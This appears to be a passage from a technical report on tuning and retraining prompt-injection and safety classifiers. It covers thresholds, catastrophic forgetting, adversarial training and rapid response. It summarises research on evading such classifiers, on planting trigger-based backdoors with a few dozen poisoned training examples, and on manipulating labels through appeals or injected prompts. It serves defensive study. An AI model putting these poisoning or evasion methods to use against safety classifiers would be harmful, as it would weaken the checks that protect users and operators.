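An operator can also leave the weights unchanged and use ordinary messages only to choose a threshold. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measures how much this helps, using recorded runs of AI agents in AgentDojo's four simulated applications (banking, office work, Slack and travel booking).

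One detector, a simple text filter that counts words and pairs of words, was trained on two applications and tested on the other two. It caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when its threshold was set to flag 1% of normal inputs in the training applications, and 87% when the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal inputs in the new application. The weights were the same, and choosing the new threshold required no attack examples.

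The other detector was a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity instead of the text. For the probe, the same change lowered the share of attacks caught from 82% to 74%. The old threshold had been flagging more than 1% of the new applications' normal inputs, so the correct threshold was higher. An operator can set a more accurate threshold using its own traffic, but that threshold may be higher than the old one.

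Sometimes no threshold separates attacks from harmless text well enough to be useful. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors on instructions hidden in outside documents. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on direct prompts, the detectors missed between 69% and 97% of the attacks that tried to hijack the model's task. For Protect AI's second public classifier, using harmless documents to set the threshold didn't help, because they scored so high that the threshold had to go to the maximum, and the classifier missed more than 98% of the attacks. An operator in that position needs to change the scores, by fine-tuning the classifier or using another one.

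A threshold chosen on data from the right application can still miss its target. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds on half of each application's tasks and tested them on the other half. For the probe on one language model, a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal inputs flagged 16%. Euanyu's target rate was 2%, but the measured rate was about 3.5% on test data with a realistic share of attacks.

### Results of training for an application

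Most published experiments in this area train a new detector on different sets of data, so they show the effect of the data more clearly than the effect of fine-tuning a public classifier. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to the training set. A "clean twin" shows the same moment in the same task as an attack example, without the injection, and a "look-alike" is formatted like an attack but contains only a harmless notice. Jacob and colleagues trained an injection detector from a Llama model with and without ordinary chatbot conversations in the training data. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares a classifier built for one domain with a general model not trained for the task.

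| Experiment | Harmless inputs flagged, before and after | Attacks caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Kale and Vishwanath, text filter | 81% → 4% of look-alikes | 92% → 85% of plainly worded attacks |
| Kale and Vishwanath, probe | 59% → 17% of clean twins | 97% → 96% of plainly worded attacks |
| Jacob and colleagues, strictest threshold | 0.32% → 0.06% of conversations | 70.9% → 53.7% of application attacks |
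| *COGNIT-Guard* | 35.7% → 0.4% | 84.6% → 98.4% |

The two rows for Kale and Vishwanath use the default threshold of 0.5 and applications that were represented in the detector's training data. The *COGNIT-Guard* row compares two different systems, so the difference in their results may reflect their designs as well as their training data. That row also covers only 238 harmless inputs, and the domain classifier flagged one of them.

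Training on harmless inputs of the right kind clearly reduces false alarms on similar inputs, but the improvement in recall at a fixed false positive rate is smaller. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal inputs in the training applications, the added examples raised the share of successful attacks that the probe caught from 91% to 95%. The difference was statistically clear for only one of the six language models. Most of the clean twins already score below a strict threshold, so teaching the probe to score them lower helps less than the results at a threshold of 0.5 suggest.

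The added examples still save the operator work. In that experiment, each flagged input goes to a slower second check, and Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of inputs carried attacks. The examples cut the number of second checks per million inputs from about 45,000 to 21,000 at the 1% threshold, and from 211,000 to 74,000 at the default threshold.

Jacob and colleagues' results also support specialisation. Their detector caught more attacks when trained only on the kind of input it had to judge. The difference was under one percentage point at a 1% false positive rate, but 17 points at 0.05%. A bank that classifies only retrieved documents might therefore do better without chat messages in the training set. If the classifier also has to judge customers' chats, leaving chat messages out of training would produce about five times as many false alarms on those chats at the strictest threshold.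 The researchers chose their thresholds on the test data, which they acknowledge an operator couldn't do, so the absolute rates are somewhat optimistic.

None of this measures robustness to an adaptive attacker. Kale and Vishwanath didn't study adaptive attacks, and Jacob and colleagues excluded optimised ones. Euanyu's model is the most similar to the bank's fine-tuned copy, but its model card gives results only after fine-tuning and lists adaptive attacks as a weakness the model shares with the original. Adding such attacks to the training set is a separate step with its own drawbacks.

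### Which examples, and how many

A random sample of ordinary traffic may be a poor source of clean training examples. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiments, a probe trained without clean examples flagged 57% of the clean twins. Adding the twins from the training tasks reduced this to 22%, while adding the same number of clean examples from other moments reduced it only to 45%. For the bank, the useful examples are harmless inputs from the places where an attack would arrive, such as ordinary invoices, since an attacker could hide an instruction in one. Look-alikes in one attack format only partly reduced false alarms in other formats.

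The ratio of safe to unsafe training examples also affects how often a classifier flags safe inputs. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a safety classifier adapted to Taiwanese usage, compared a training set that reflected real-world conditions with sets containing equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. One balanced set produced about five times as many false positives as the realistic set, and another produced nearly nine times as many. When half the training examples are attacks, the classifier learns to predict attacks too often.

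A few thousand training examples may be enough. Jacob and colleagues' detector caught 62.0% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate after training on 1,000 examples, 89.6% after 5,000 and 94.8% after 20,000. In *TWGuard*, the false positive rate remained manageable when the training set was reduced from 16,000 examples to 1,000.

Small training sets make the outcome less predictable. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes fine-tuning a deployed safety classifier on 480 labelled examples after its traffic had changed. Recall varied by 4.9 percentage points across five training runs that used identical data but different random starting values. An operator who trains once and sees recall rise by three points can't be sure that the data caused the increase.

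A copy's low false positive rate also lasts only as long as the traffic keeps the same format. In *PIDS-Bench*, a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier flagged 71.9% of harmless inputs wrapped in JSON and 91.8% of harmless inputs that began with a prefix resembling an authoritative instruction. A bank that redesigns the template around its customers' messages could trigger a similar failure without any attacker, and would then have to raise the threshold or retrain the classifier.

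## How fine-tuning can weaken a classifier

A bank that fine-tunes a public classifier on its own traffic can end up with a copy that misses attacks the original caught. Almost all of the traffic is acceptable, so training rewards the verdict "acceptable", and the bank's examples may contain nothing that preserves the classifier's ability to detect rare attacks. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. Attackers write part of the traffic, so they can make the loss worse by planting examples in it.

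### Why ordinary traffic erases knowledge of attacks

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a classifier that passes everything is right 99.9% of the time, and training on those requests pulls the scores toward passing everything. Let p be the probability the classifier gives that a training example is an attack. With the usual loss, each acceptable request pushes the raw score down in proportion to p, and each attack pushes it up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose p is 0.001 for every request. In a batch of 1,000, the 999 acceptable requests push down with a total of 999 × 0.001 = 0.999, and the single attack pushes up with 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. These cancel, so the overall level of the scores can settle there. If the operator has removed all the attacks from the training set, nothing pushes the scores up and they keep falling.

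Fine-tuning on customers' messages also lowers the scores of attacks, because attacks share many ordinary words with those messages and the classifier adds the same bias term to every input's score. The loss counts only errors on the training examples, so if those include no requests in cipher, the loss doesn't rise when the classifier stops detecting such requests.

Fine-tuning can lower a classifier's scores without making it worse at separating attacks from ordinary messages. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, attacks scored 3 on average and the public classifier caught 75% of them at a 1% false positive rate. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 1, recall at the old threshold drops to 37%, but the bank can restore it by lowering the threshold by 1. If fine-tuning lowers only the attacks' average score, from 3 to 1, recall at a 1% false positive rate drops to 9%.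 The bank can't undo that by moving the threshold, because the scores of attacks and ordinary messages now overlap too much.

Language models can lose safety training in a similar way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on 14,624 harmless questions and answers from each of two public collections. Every fine-tuned model complied with more of the 440 unsafe test requests than its original did. The increase was much smaller when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of the increase.

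Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that it can be complete after as few as 100 harmless examples, and says earlier work attributed it to a few unusual examples, aggressive training settings or the shape of the loss function. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that harmless data weaken a model more when they resemble its original safety training data. If the same is true of classifiers, a bank has reason to worry, because the ordinary messages it most wants the classifier to stop flagging are the ones that look like attacks.

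### An experiment on three safety classifiers

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* tests whether harmless training data can ruin a safety classifier. The researchers fine-tuned Granite Guardian, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and made three passes through the data, for a total of about 190 updates.

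They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords. An output counted as a refusal, as compliance or, if it matched neither, as ambiguous. They also examined the models' activations, the numbers that the internal layers compute from an input. If μ_h and μ_b are the average activations for harmful and benign prompts, and σ_h and σ_b are the average distances of individual prompts from those averages, the separation between the two groups is

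‖μ_h − μ_b‖ / (σ_h + σ_b).

The paper calls this the Fisher score. It is high when the groups are far apart and each group is compact, and zero when their averages are the same. Each cell in the table gives the results for the original model, the fine-tuned model and a model fine-tuned with the paper's proposed remedy.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts refused | Ambiguous outputs | Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|
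| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% → 0% → 75% | 15% → 100% → 20% | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% → 5% → 20% | 65% → 90% → 80% | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% → 15% → 25% | 90% → 75% → 65% | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 |

The remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that discourages certain changes. Before fine-tuning, the researchers record the model's activations on 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts, some of them repeats. From these they compute 32 directions for each of several layers, chosen to capture the difference between the two groups. During fine-tuning, they run the same kind of prompts through the old and new models and minimise

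task loss + λ × Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h_new − h_old)‖².

h_old and h_new are the activations for the same prompt, U selects the 32 directions, and F gives more weight to directions in which the activations are large. The sum is over the chosen layers. The activations can still move in any other direction without penalty. The strength of the penalty, λ, rises when the gradients of the two parts of the loss point in opposite directions and falls when they point in similar directions, so the penalty is strongest when the new task would do the most damage.

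With the penalty, Granite Guardian again refused 75% of the harmful prompts. Its activations still moved about 63% as far along the protected directions as they did without the penalty, but the harmful and benign groups stayed apart. The researchers conclude that the separation between the groups matters more than how far the activations move. They also suggest that safety classifiers are more fragile than general language models because the classifiers concentrate their representation of harm in a few directions, which fine-tuning can easily overwrite.

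### How far the result applies to a bank

Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, contains no safety verdicts. Training on it teaches a classifier to answer instructions, so the classifier may stop classifying altogether, which is a different failure from learning to call attacks acceptable. After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's outputs were all ambiguous, and none complied with the harmful prompts. A bank whose software blocks every input without a clear verdict would have blocked everything, including customers' messages, and would have noticed within minutes. A bank that fine-tunes on labeled messages keeps training the model to give verdicts.

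The keyword search is also a poor measure of classification, because a classifier flags a prompt by writing "unsafe" or "yes", which a search for refusal phrases can miss. By this measure, the original Llama Guard 3 refused 5% of the harmful prompts and improved after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Yet the original model had caught 99 of 100 plainly unsafe prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's tests.

With 20 prompts, the percentages are rough. Granite Guardian's original 85% represents 17 refusals, which is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. Its fall to zero is still far too large to be chance. Chance is harder to rule out for WildGuard's fall from seven refusals to one. Granite Guardian's 15 refusals after the remedy are statistically indistinguishable from its original 17.

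The link between separation and behaviour is weaker than the paper claims. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell, and Llama Guard 3's score fell while its refusals rose. Only Granite Guardian fits the expected pattern, but after fine-tuning, its distance between the groups, Fisher score and similarity to the original activations are all exactly 0.00. This could happen if the model's activations all became zero, or if a numerical fault replaced them with zeros. The paper gives one result for each condition, so a reader can't tell whether a second run would also produce zeros.

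A larger test on WildGuard used harmful prompts from four public collections, and Llama Guard 3 judged WildGuard's outputs. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. The pattern held in all four collections, so the effect is more likely to be real. But this test also evaluates the text WildGuard writes rather than whether its verdicts are correct, which is what an operator needs to know.

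The experiment is good evidence that careless training can destroy a safety classifier, even with harmless data and a method that keeps the original weights frozen. It doesn't show that training on a bank's labelled messages would do the same.

### A classifier that survived six rounds of retraining

Careful retraining does not have to cause forgetting. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor updated six times between April and June 2026, each time because customers' traffic had exposed a gap. Sangfor's staff confirmed the gap and collected at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmful, and another automated step checked the labels and discarded some examples the classifier already handled well.

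The paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. On requests that help people gamble, one of the gaps, F1 rose from 60 to 99 in the round that addressed it. On five of six public benchmarks for general safety classification, the final version scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than the first. It scored 0.2 points lower on the sixth.

Sangfor started each round from the general-purpose base model and trained on all the data it had kept from earlier rounds. This avoids forgetting because the old examples remain in the training set. A bank that downloads Prompt Guard can't do the same, because it gets the weights but not the attacks used to train them. Sangfor also used fixed test sets, so its results don't show how well the final version would detect inputs optimised to evade it.

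### Remedies for forgetting

The remedy closest to Sangfor's practice is replay, mixing examples from the earlier training into the new training set. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that replay has considerably reduced forgetting but has no formal guarantee. The replayed examples should include some that the classifier already labels correctly. When Ming and colleagues kept only the examples that the current version misclassified or classified with low confidence, F1 fell by about 9 points in both cases they tested. On the gambling requests, recall dropped from 99% to 90% and the false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 8.8%.

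A bank without the original data can use public collections of attacks instead. It could also score a varied set of prompts with the public classifier and train its copy to reproduce those scores as well as its own labels. Fraser and colleagues' result with self-generated answers suggests this would disturb the model less, though they tested it only on language models. The copy would also learn the public classifier's mistakes on those prompts, so the bank should correct any scores it knows are wrong.

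Balancing the classes keeps the rare attacks from disappearing among ordinary messages. *TWGuard* found that equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples led to many more false positives, but the bank can correct much of this with the threshold. In a well-calibrated classifier, the share of attacks in the training data, π, adds

ln[π / (1 − π)]

to every raw score. With equal numbers this is 0, and with one attack in 1,000 it is −6.9. A copy trained on equal numbers therefore gives raw scores that are 6.9 too high for the bank's traffic. A score of 0.5 from such a copy corresponds to a real probability of only about 0.001, and the bank would need a threshold of 0.999 to flag only messages that are more likely than not to be attacks. The correction works if the balanced set contains the same kinds of message as the traffic, in different proportions.

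The right balance of harmful and harmless training examples also depends on which mistakes the current classifier makes. Sangfor's first version missed more than half of the harmful gambling requests, so the difficult examples were mostly harmful. Ming and colleagues compensated by keeping more of the easy harmless examples than of the easy harmful ones. When they reversed the proportions, the false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 8.0%.

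A low learning rate makes each update smaller, which limits how far a short training run can move the weights, but it offers little protection if the data all push in one direction. Fraser and colleagues found damage at a rate of 0.00002, and the same rate caused damage in the experiment on the three safety classifiers. Sangfor used 0.00015, more than seven times as high, and kept its classifier's general performance. The comparison isn't exact, because Sangfor started from a base model that still had to learn the task, but it suggests that the contents of the training set matter more than the rate.

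Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, is another precaution with mixed results. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) trained a small classifier further on jailbreaks alone and then tested it on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. F1 was 85% with LoRA and 80% when all the weights could change. A classifier that flagged all of these prompts would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of 80.3%. Full fine-tuning may therefore have produced a classifier that flagged nearly everything, the reverse of what happens when the training data are all acceptable. LoRA didn't protect Granite Guardian, but it seems to have prevented this problem here.

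The effectiveness of a penalty on drift, such as the one that brought Granite Guardian back to 75%, depends on the prompts it uses. On WildGuard, successful attacks in the physical harm category rose from 0% to 10% with the penalty, which the researchers attribute to having too few physical harm prompts among their 38 distinct harmful ones. Keeping a fine-tuned copy close to the public model may also help attackers. Chin and colleagues tested two training methods that do this on image classifiers, and attacks built on the public network were more successful against the resulting copies than against those made with ordinary fine-tuning. A bank may have to accept some of that risk to keep the original model's ability to recognize attacks.

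Whatever training method the bank chooses, it needs a fixed regression set of attacks and ordinary messages that it never trains on and runs through each new copy before deployment. The set should include kinds of attack absent from the bank's traffic, because the copy is most likely to lose the ability to detect those. Running the public classifier on the same set shows whether fine-tuning has made the copy worse. Fraser and colleagues found that repeating one training run with a different random seed could change the share of unsafe requests a model fulfilled from 73% to 82%, so one good result may partly reflect luck.

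Sangfor uses such a test to decide whether to deploy a new version. F1 must be at least 95 on the new threat and must not have fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. The limit applies to each round separately, so a classifier could in principle lose 30 points on an earlier threat over six rounds without failing. Comparing each new version with the best earlier version, as well as the latest one, would prevent that.

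### Wrong labels

All of these remedies require correct labels, but few operators can pay people to label all their traffic. Using the classifier's own past decisions as labels is cheaper, but it copies the classifier's errors into the training set. Suppose the bank takes 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and labels them with a classifier that has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier misses 25 attacks, which enter the training set labelled as acceptable. It flags 999 ordinary messages, so 93% of the examples labelled as attacks are harmless. A copy trained on this set learns to repeat the false alarms that the bank wanted to remove.

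People reviewing the flagged messages would correct the 999 errors among them but would never see the 25 missed attacks. Those attacks are also unlikely to be a random sample. If most of them are in cipher, the copy learns that ciphered requests are acceptable, and each retraining reinforces a weakness that some attackers have already found.

The bank could have a separate language model label the traffic. This helps if the model's mistakes differ from the classifier's, but the automatic judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did little better than guessing on difficult cases. An attacker could also use a prompt injection to control which label the model assigns.

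User appeals are another source of labels. If a customer complains that the chatbot blocked a harmless question, the bank may want to add the question to its training set as acceptable, but an attacker can make the same complaint. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user could change a language model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, once the developer trained on the feedback. They didn't study safety classifiers, but an operator who trains on unreviewed appeals gives users the same kind of influence.

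### How few planted examples are enough

Scattered label errors make a classifier less accurate, but planted examples can do more harm because an attacker can design them all to teach the same mistake. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, which makes a model behave as they want when an input contains a chosen trigger and normally otherwise. A safety classifier with a backdoor would pass unacceptable inputs that contain the trigger.

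Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted examples needed to poison a model hardly depends on the size of its training set. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, reports that 250 malicious documents were enough for every model size. They saw the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

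In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in safety classifiers. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to detect requests related to biological harm, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, and added harmful examples that contained a trigger and were labeled "harmless". With 32 of these, about 0.1% of the largest set, the backdoor worked almost every time at all three sizes. On a classifier based on one of Anthropic's models and trained on internal data, 32 planted examples let 67 of 100 harmful inputs through and 128 let all 100 through, though the researchers did only one training run for each number of planted examples.

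The attacker in that study is an insider who can edit the training data and choose the labels. Someone who writes to the bank's chatbot can't do this directly, but can do it indirectly if the bank accepts labels from appeals or from a model that the attacker can mislead. The bank's own classifier can also supply the wrong label, since any attack it misses enters the next training set labeled as acceptable. A backdoor trained this way would remain even after the bank fixed the flaw that let the examples in.

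Correct labels don't rule out poisoning either. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, studied systems that collect new jailbreaks, have a language model write variations of them and train a classifier on the results. By tampering only with the jailbreaks they submitted, which affected at most 1% of the training data, they made classifiers miss up to 96% of harmful inputs containing a trigger, or flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless input.

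Causing false alarms can also help an attacker evade the classifier. If the bank's copy begins to flag ordinary questions about mortgages, the bank may raise the threshold to stop the complaints, which would let more attacks of every kind through.

### Defences against poisoning

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. Some remove suspicious examples before training, some reduce their influence during training, and some check the finished model for signs of poisoning. The bank can use all three, since it controls the data and has the weights.

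Reviewing a random sample before training becomes less effective at catching planted examples as the data grow. If 32 planted examples are mixed with about 8,000 others, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one. With 33,000 others, the chance is about 39%. The reviewer also has to recognise the example as planted. A more efficient review would concentrate on harmful-looking text labelled "acceptable", which a second classifier could help find, and on groups of messages that share an unusual phrase.

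Huang and colleagues tested using a language model to screen each submitted jailbreak. It rejected 3.8% of the clean examples and let through 10.3% of the poisoned ones, including 24.1% of the kind hardest to detect. In the experiments, 18 poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data. To get that many past the screen at the average rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175, which an operator might notice. Cleaning the detected examples instead of discarding them worked badly. It removed everything in 35% of cases and left traces of the attacker's text in 56%.

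Replacing the model that writes the variations was more effective. The false positive rate on the attacker's chosen subject fell from 98% to 0% with a language model that Meta had trained to resist injected instructions. Both tests used fixed, handwritten attacks, so they are weak evidence of how either defense would perform against an attacker who designs the planted text with the screen or the new model in mind. Huang and colleagues expect such an attacker to do considerably better.

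Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting who can edit the training data. The bank could do the equivalent by keeping unreviewed traffic out of the training set and limiting how many examples can come from one customer. If the limit is one, an attacker who needs 32 examples needs 32 customer accounts, which is a serious obstacle if the bank checks its customers' identities. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before retraining begins, partly to make poisoning harder. Preparation takes about two hours of staff time per round. Ming and colleagues didn't test this safeguard against deliberate poisoning. The later steps resemble the process that Huang and colleagues attacked, because both use collected examples as instructions to a language model.

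Checks on the finished copy are less dependable. A fixed regression set won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger. Bowers and colleagues looked for a more general sign, a loss of robustness to other attacks. Some of the classifiers with backdoors did become less robust, but in others the loss was small enough that testers would probably have missed it. The researchers used fixed sets of attacks, and human testers who adapted their attempts might have noticed more. They suggest that an automated search for triggers, guided by the classifier's scores, could also work, but they haven't tried it.

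If the bank finds planted examples after deployment, retraining the poisoned copy on clean data may not be enough, because backdoors can persist through later training, as Huang and colleagues point out. Sangfor can discard a bad round because it starts each version from the base model. The bank can do the same by starting every copy from the public weights. If it also records where each training example came from, it can retrain without a particular customer's messages.

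## Training the classifier on attacks

Ordinary traffic contains few attacks, so a bank that wants its fine-tuned copy to learn from them has to add them to the training data. It can collect attacks from its traffic or generate them against its own classifier. Adversarial training generates attacks repeatedly and trains each version of the classifier on those that fooled the previous version.

### Training on the worst rewrite

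Let x be a training example with label y, and let A(x) be all the ways of rewriting x that keep its meaning. If L is the loss and θ stands for the classifier's weights, adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average of [max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y)].

Training the classifier on attacks is a min-max problem. The attacker picks the rewrite of an input x that maximises the classifier's loss, and the defender picks the weights that minimise the loss on those rewrites. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the attacker and minimises the loss on x itself.

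A linear classifier shows how ordinary and adversarial training differ. Suppose one version scores an attack 10 above the threshold with a weight vector of length 5, and another scores it 20 above with a weight vector of length 25. Ordinary training favors the second version because its score is higher. But an attacker's change of length 1 can lower the first version's score by at most 5, so that version still flags the attack. A change of the same length can lower the second version's score by 25, which lets the attack through. Adversarial training favors the first version because evading it takes a larger edit, even though its original score is lower.

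With text, no formula gives the worst rewrite, so the trainer has to search for it.

### One round of training

*DARWIN* describes a complete training loop that starts from Qwen3Guard 8B and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites harmful requests to get them past the current classifier and harmless requests to get them flagged. The language model tries up to 20 rewrites per request and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. If every rewrite fails, it keeps the last one.

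A second language model compares each rewrite with the original and discards any rewrite that changes the task or the correct label. The remaining rewrites take their labels from the originals, not from the classifier's predictions.

The training set for each round contains 25 harmful rewrites, 225 harmless rewrites, and the 250 original requests. The originals and the rewrites have equal weight in the loss, which helps the classifier stay accurate on plain text. After one pass through these 500 examples, the next round begins with attacks on the updated classifier. A bank could run the same loop starting from confirmed attacks and its customers' messages.

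Across nine public collections of harmful prompts, the final classifier caught 95.0% on average, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. A version trained on a fixed set of generated attacks reached 89.6%, so about half the improvement came from generating attacks during training. When the attacker kept evolving but got no feedback from the current classifier, the average was 91.7%.

These results are static because the nine collections are fixed, so they can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness to adaptive attacks. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the prompts in HarmBench, one of the nine, but an adaptive attack in the same paper succeeded against it on 99.7% of HarmBench prompts within 60 queries each.

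The search during training is also weaker than a determined attacker's. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, 20 attempts find a rewrite that evades the classifier 64% of the time, and 60 attempts find one 95% of the time. The classifier can't learn from rewrites that the shorter search missed.

### Perturbing embeddings

Producing 250 rewrites can take 5,000 attempts a round, at 20 attempts per request. Searching for individual tokens is even harder, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible four-token sequences.

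A cheaper method skips the text. The classifier converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the trainer can alter those numbers directly. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings and ε is the largest change allowed, the change that raises the loss fastest is

δ = ε × g / |g|.

One gradient calculation gives the direction in which to change the whole input, and repeating it a few times usually finds a more damaging change. The trainer doesn't need a language model to write the attacks.

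The drawback is that δ may not match any text an attacker could type. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) optimised prompt embeddings to make a language model's answers safer. The changes reliably altered the answers, but in every case the new embeddings were still closest to the original tokens, so converting them back to text gave the original prompt.

Conversely, real attacks may lie outside the allowed change. Suppose the nearest other token is at distance 1 from a token in the input. An embedding moved by less than 0.5 is still closest to the original token, so training with ε = 0.4 doesn't cover even the smallest word replacement. Raising ε brings replacements within range, but the altered embeddings may then represent a sentence with a different meaning, and the label may be wrong. A second model can't check the label because the altered embeddings have no corresponding text.

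*SecPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to resist prompt injection, tested a method that reduces the computation needed to train on attacks. The researchers gave each training example ten extra positions whose embeddings the attacker could adjust freely, starting from those of common words such as "the" and "and". They tried six configurations on Llama 3.1 8B. Between 2.2% and 7.0% of injections succeeded against the resulting models, compared with 1.8% against a model trained on fixed text attacks, the simplest alternative. Safety classifiers have a different task, so the result may not apply to them.

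### Added layers for Llama Guard

In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make existing classifiers more robust without changing their weights. They compared the internal layers of Llama Guard on original and altered texts. The alterations shifted the embeddings from the start, but the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" stayed almost the same until layer 27 of 32 and then moved apart. The researchers concluded that correcting the shift early would be best.

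They froze Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 and inserted a small trainable network after the embeddings. If x stands for the embeddings of an input, the next layer receives

x + γ × Δ(x),

where Δ is the network's correction and γ is a trainable number that starts at or near zero. At first the classifier behaves almost exactly as before, and the correction grows during training. Further additions adjust how strongly later layers attend to each token, and a filter smooths out rapid variation between neighbouring tokens in the first few layers. By the paper's account, all this adds less than 0.1% to the number of parameters and about 2% to the running time.

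The training set had only 600 examples, half of them original texts and half texts altered by adding endings, replacing words or rewriting sentences. The new networks learned to reproduce the original classifier's labels. For an altered text, the target was presumably the label the classifier gave the unaltered version, since copying its label for the altered one would preserve any mistake the alteration caused.

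Lv and colleagues tested 12 attack methods on three public collections, with 100 examples per method and collection. Their baseline was STShield, an earlier defence that adds a marker token to a language model's output to signal a jailbreak. They had to adapt it from chat models to classifiers, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Averaging the paper's results over the 12 attacks gives these accuracies:

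| Classifier | Test collection | No defence, attacked | STShield, attacked | Gamma-Guard, attacked | Gamma-Guard, unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | BeaverTails | 3% | 72% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | XSTest | 2% | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | AdvBench | 22% | 69% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | BeaverTails | 5% | 70% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | XSTest | 15% | 69% | 84% | 94% |
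| Llama Guard 2 8B | AdvBench | 1% | 70% | 78% | 94% |

The average gain over the whole table is about 80 percentage points, which is lower than the 90 described in the paper's abstract but still very large for 600 examples.

On five of the attacks on BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 scored between 58% and 72% with the embedding correction alone. It scored between 94% and 98% with attention corrections at every fifth layer as well.

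The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered texts, where both original classifiers scored 100%. That score is partly due to the test's design, since the researchers accepted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human agreed on it. The drop is still real, because AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and the modified Llama Guard 3's accuracy of 92% there means that it missed 8 of every 100 unaltered requests it had previously caught.

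Lv and colleagues trained and tested on the same three collections and the same broad kinds of attack, and they don't report rerunning any attack against the modified classifier. The table therefore shows resistance only to familiar kinds of attack. An attacker who obtained the added networks could compute gradients through them and search for new attacks.

### Retraining on attacks from use

An operator can also wait for attacks to appear and retrain the classifier on them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a classifier that withstands every attack from the start. They placed Llama Guard 2 in front of three language models and showed it a few successful jailbreaks from each of six families.

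A few examples are not enough for training, so the researchers had a language model write about 1,000 variants per attack family, each applying the same trick to a different harmful request. They fine-tuned the classifier on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then reset the threshold so that the system refused as many requests as before.

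After the classifier was trained on variants of one example from each attack family, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks that changed the trick, for instance by using a different cipher, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. When the researchers trained it only on the observed examples, repeated to fill the training set, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with 1.3% with the full set of variants.

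Fine-tuning on harmless messages allows a lower threshold, which may account for some of the gain. Peng and colleagues took the harmless training examples and the test for false alarms from the same collection, which was probably not in Llama Guard 2's original training data.

The generated variants also need checking. In one printed example, the language model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for a bomb, but it wrote a question about how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. Training on that prompt labeled as an attack would teach the classifier to block a harmless question.

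All the test attacks existed before the retraining, including the varied ones used to simulate an attacker's response. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knew about the method could design attacks to get around it. They also point out that retraining after an attack suits systems where one failure does little harm. If a single dangerous answer can do serious harm, the operator learns about the attack too late.

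Later systems have concentrated on finding the attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* retrains when an input looks unlike anything in its training data, and in tests, more complex jailbreaks needed more updates. Ming and colleagues, whose classifier Sangfor retrained six times, object that harmful content in ordinary language may never trigger this retraining. Their system represents each conversation's meaning as a list of numbers and measures the conversation's average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It sets aside conversations that are farther away than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours, groups them by similarity, and sends any group of at least 30 to a person.

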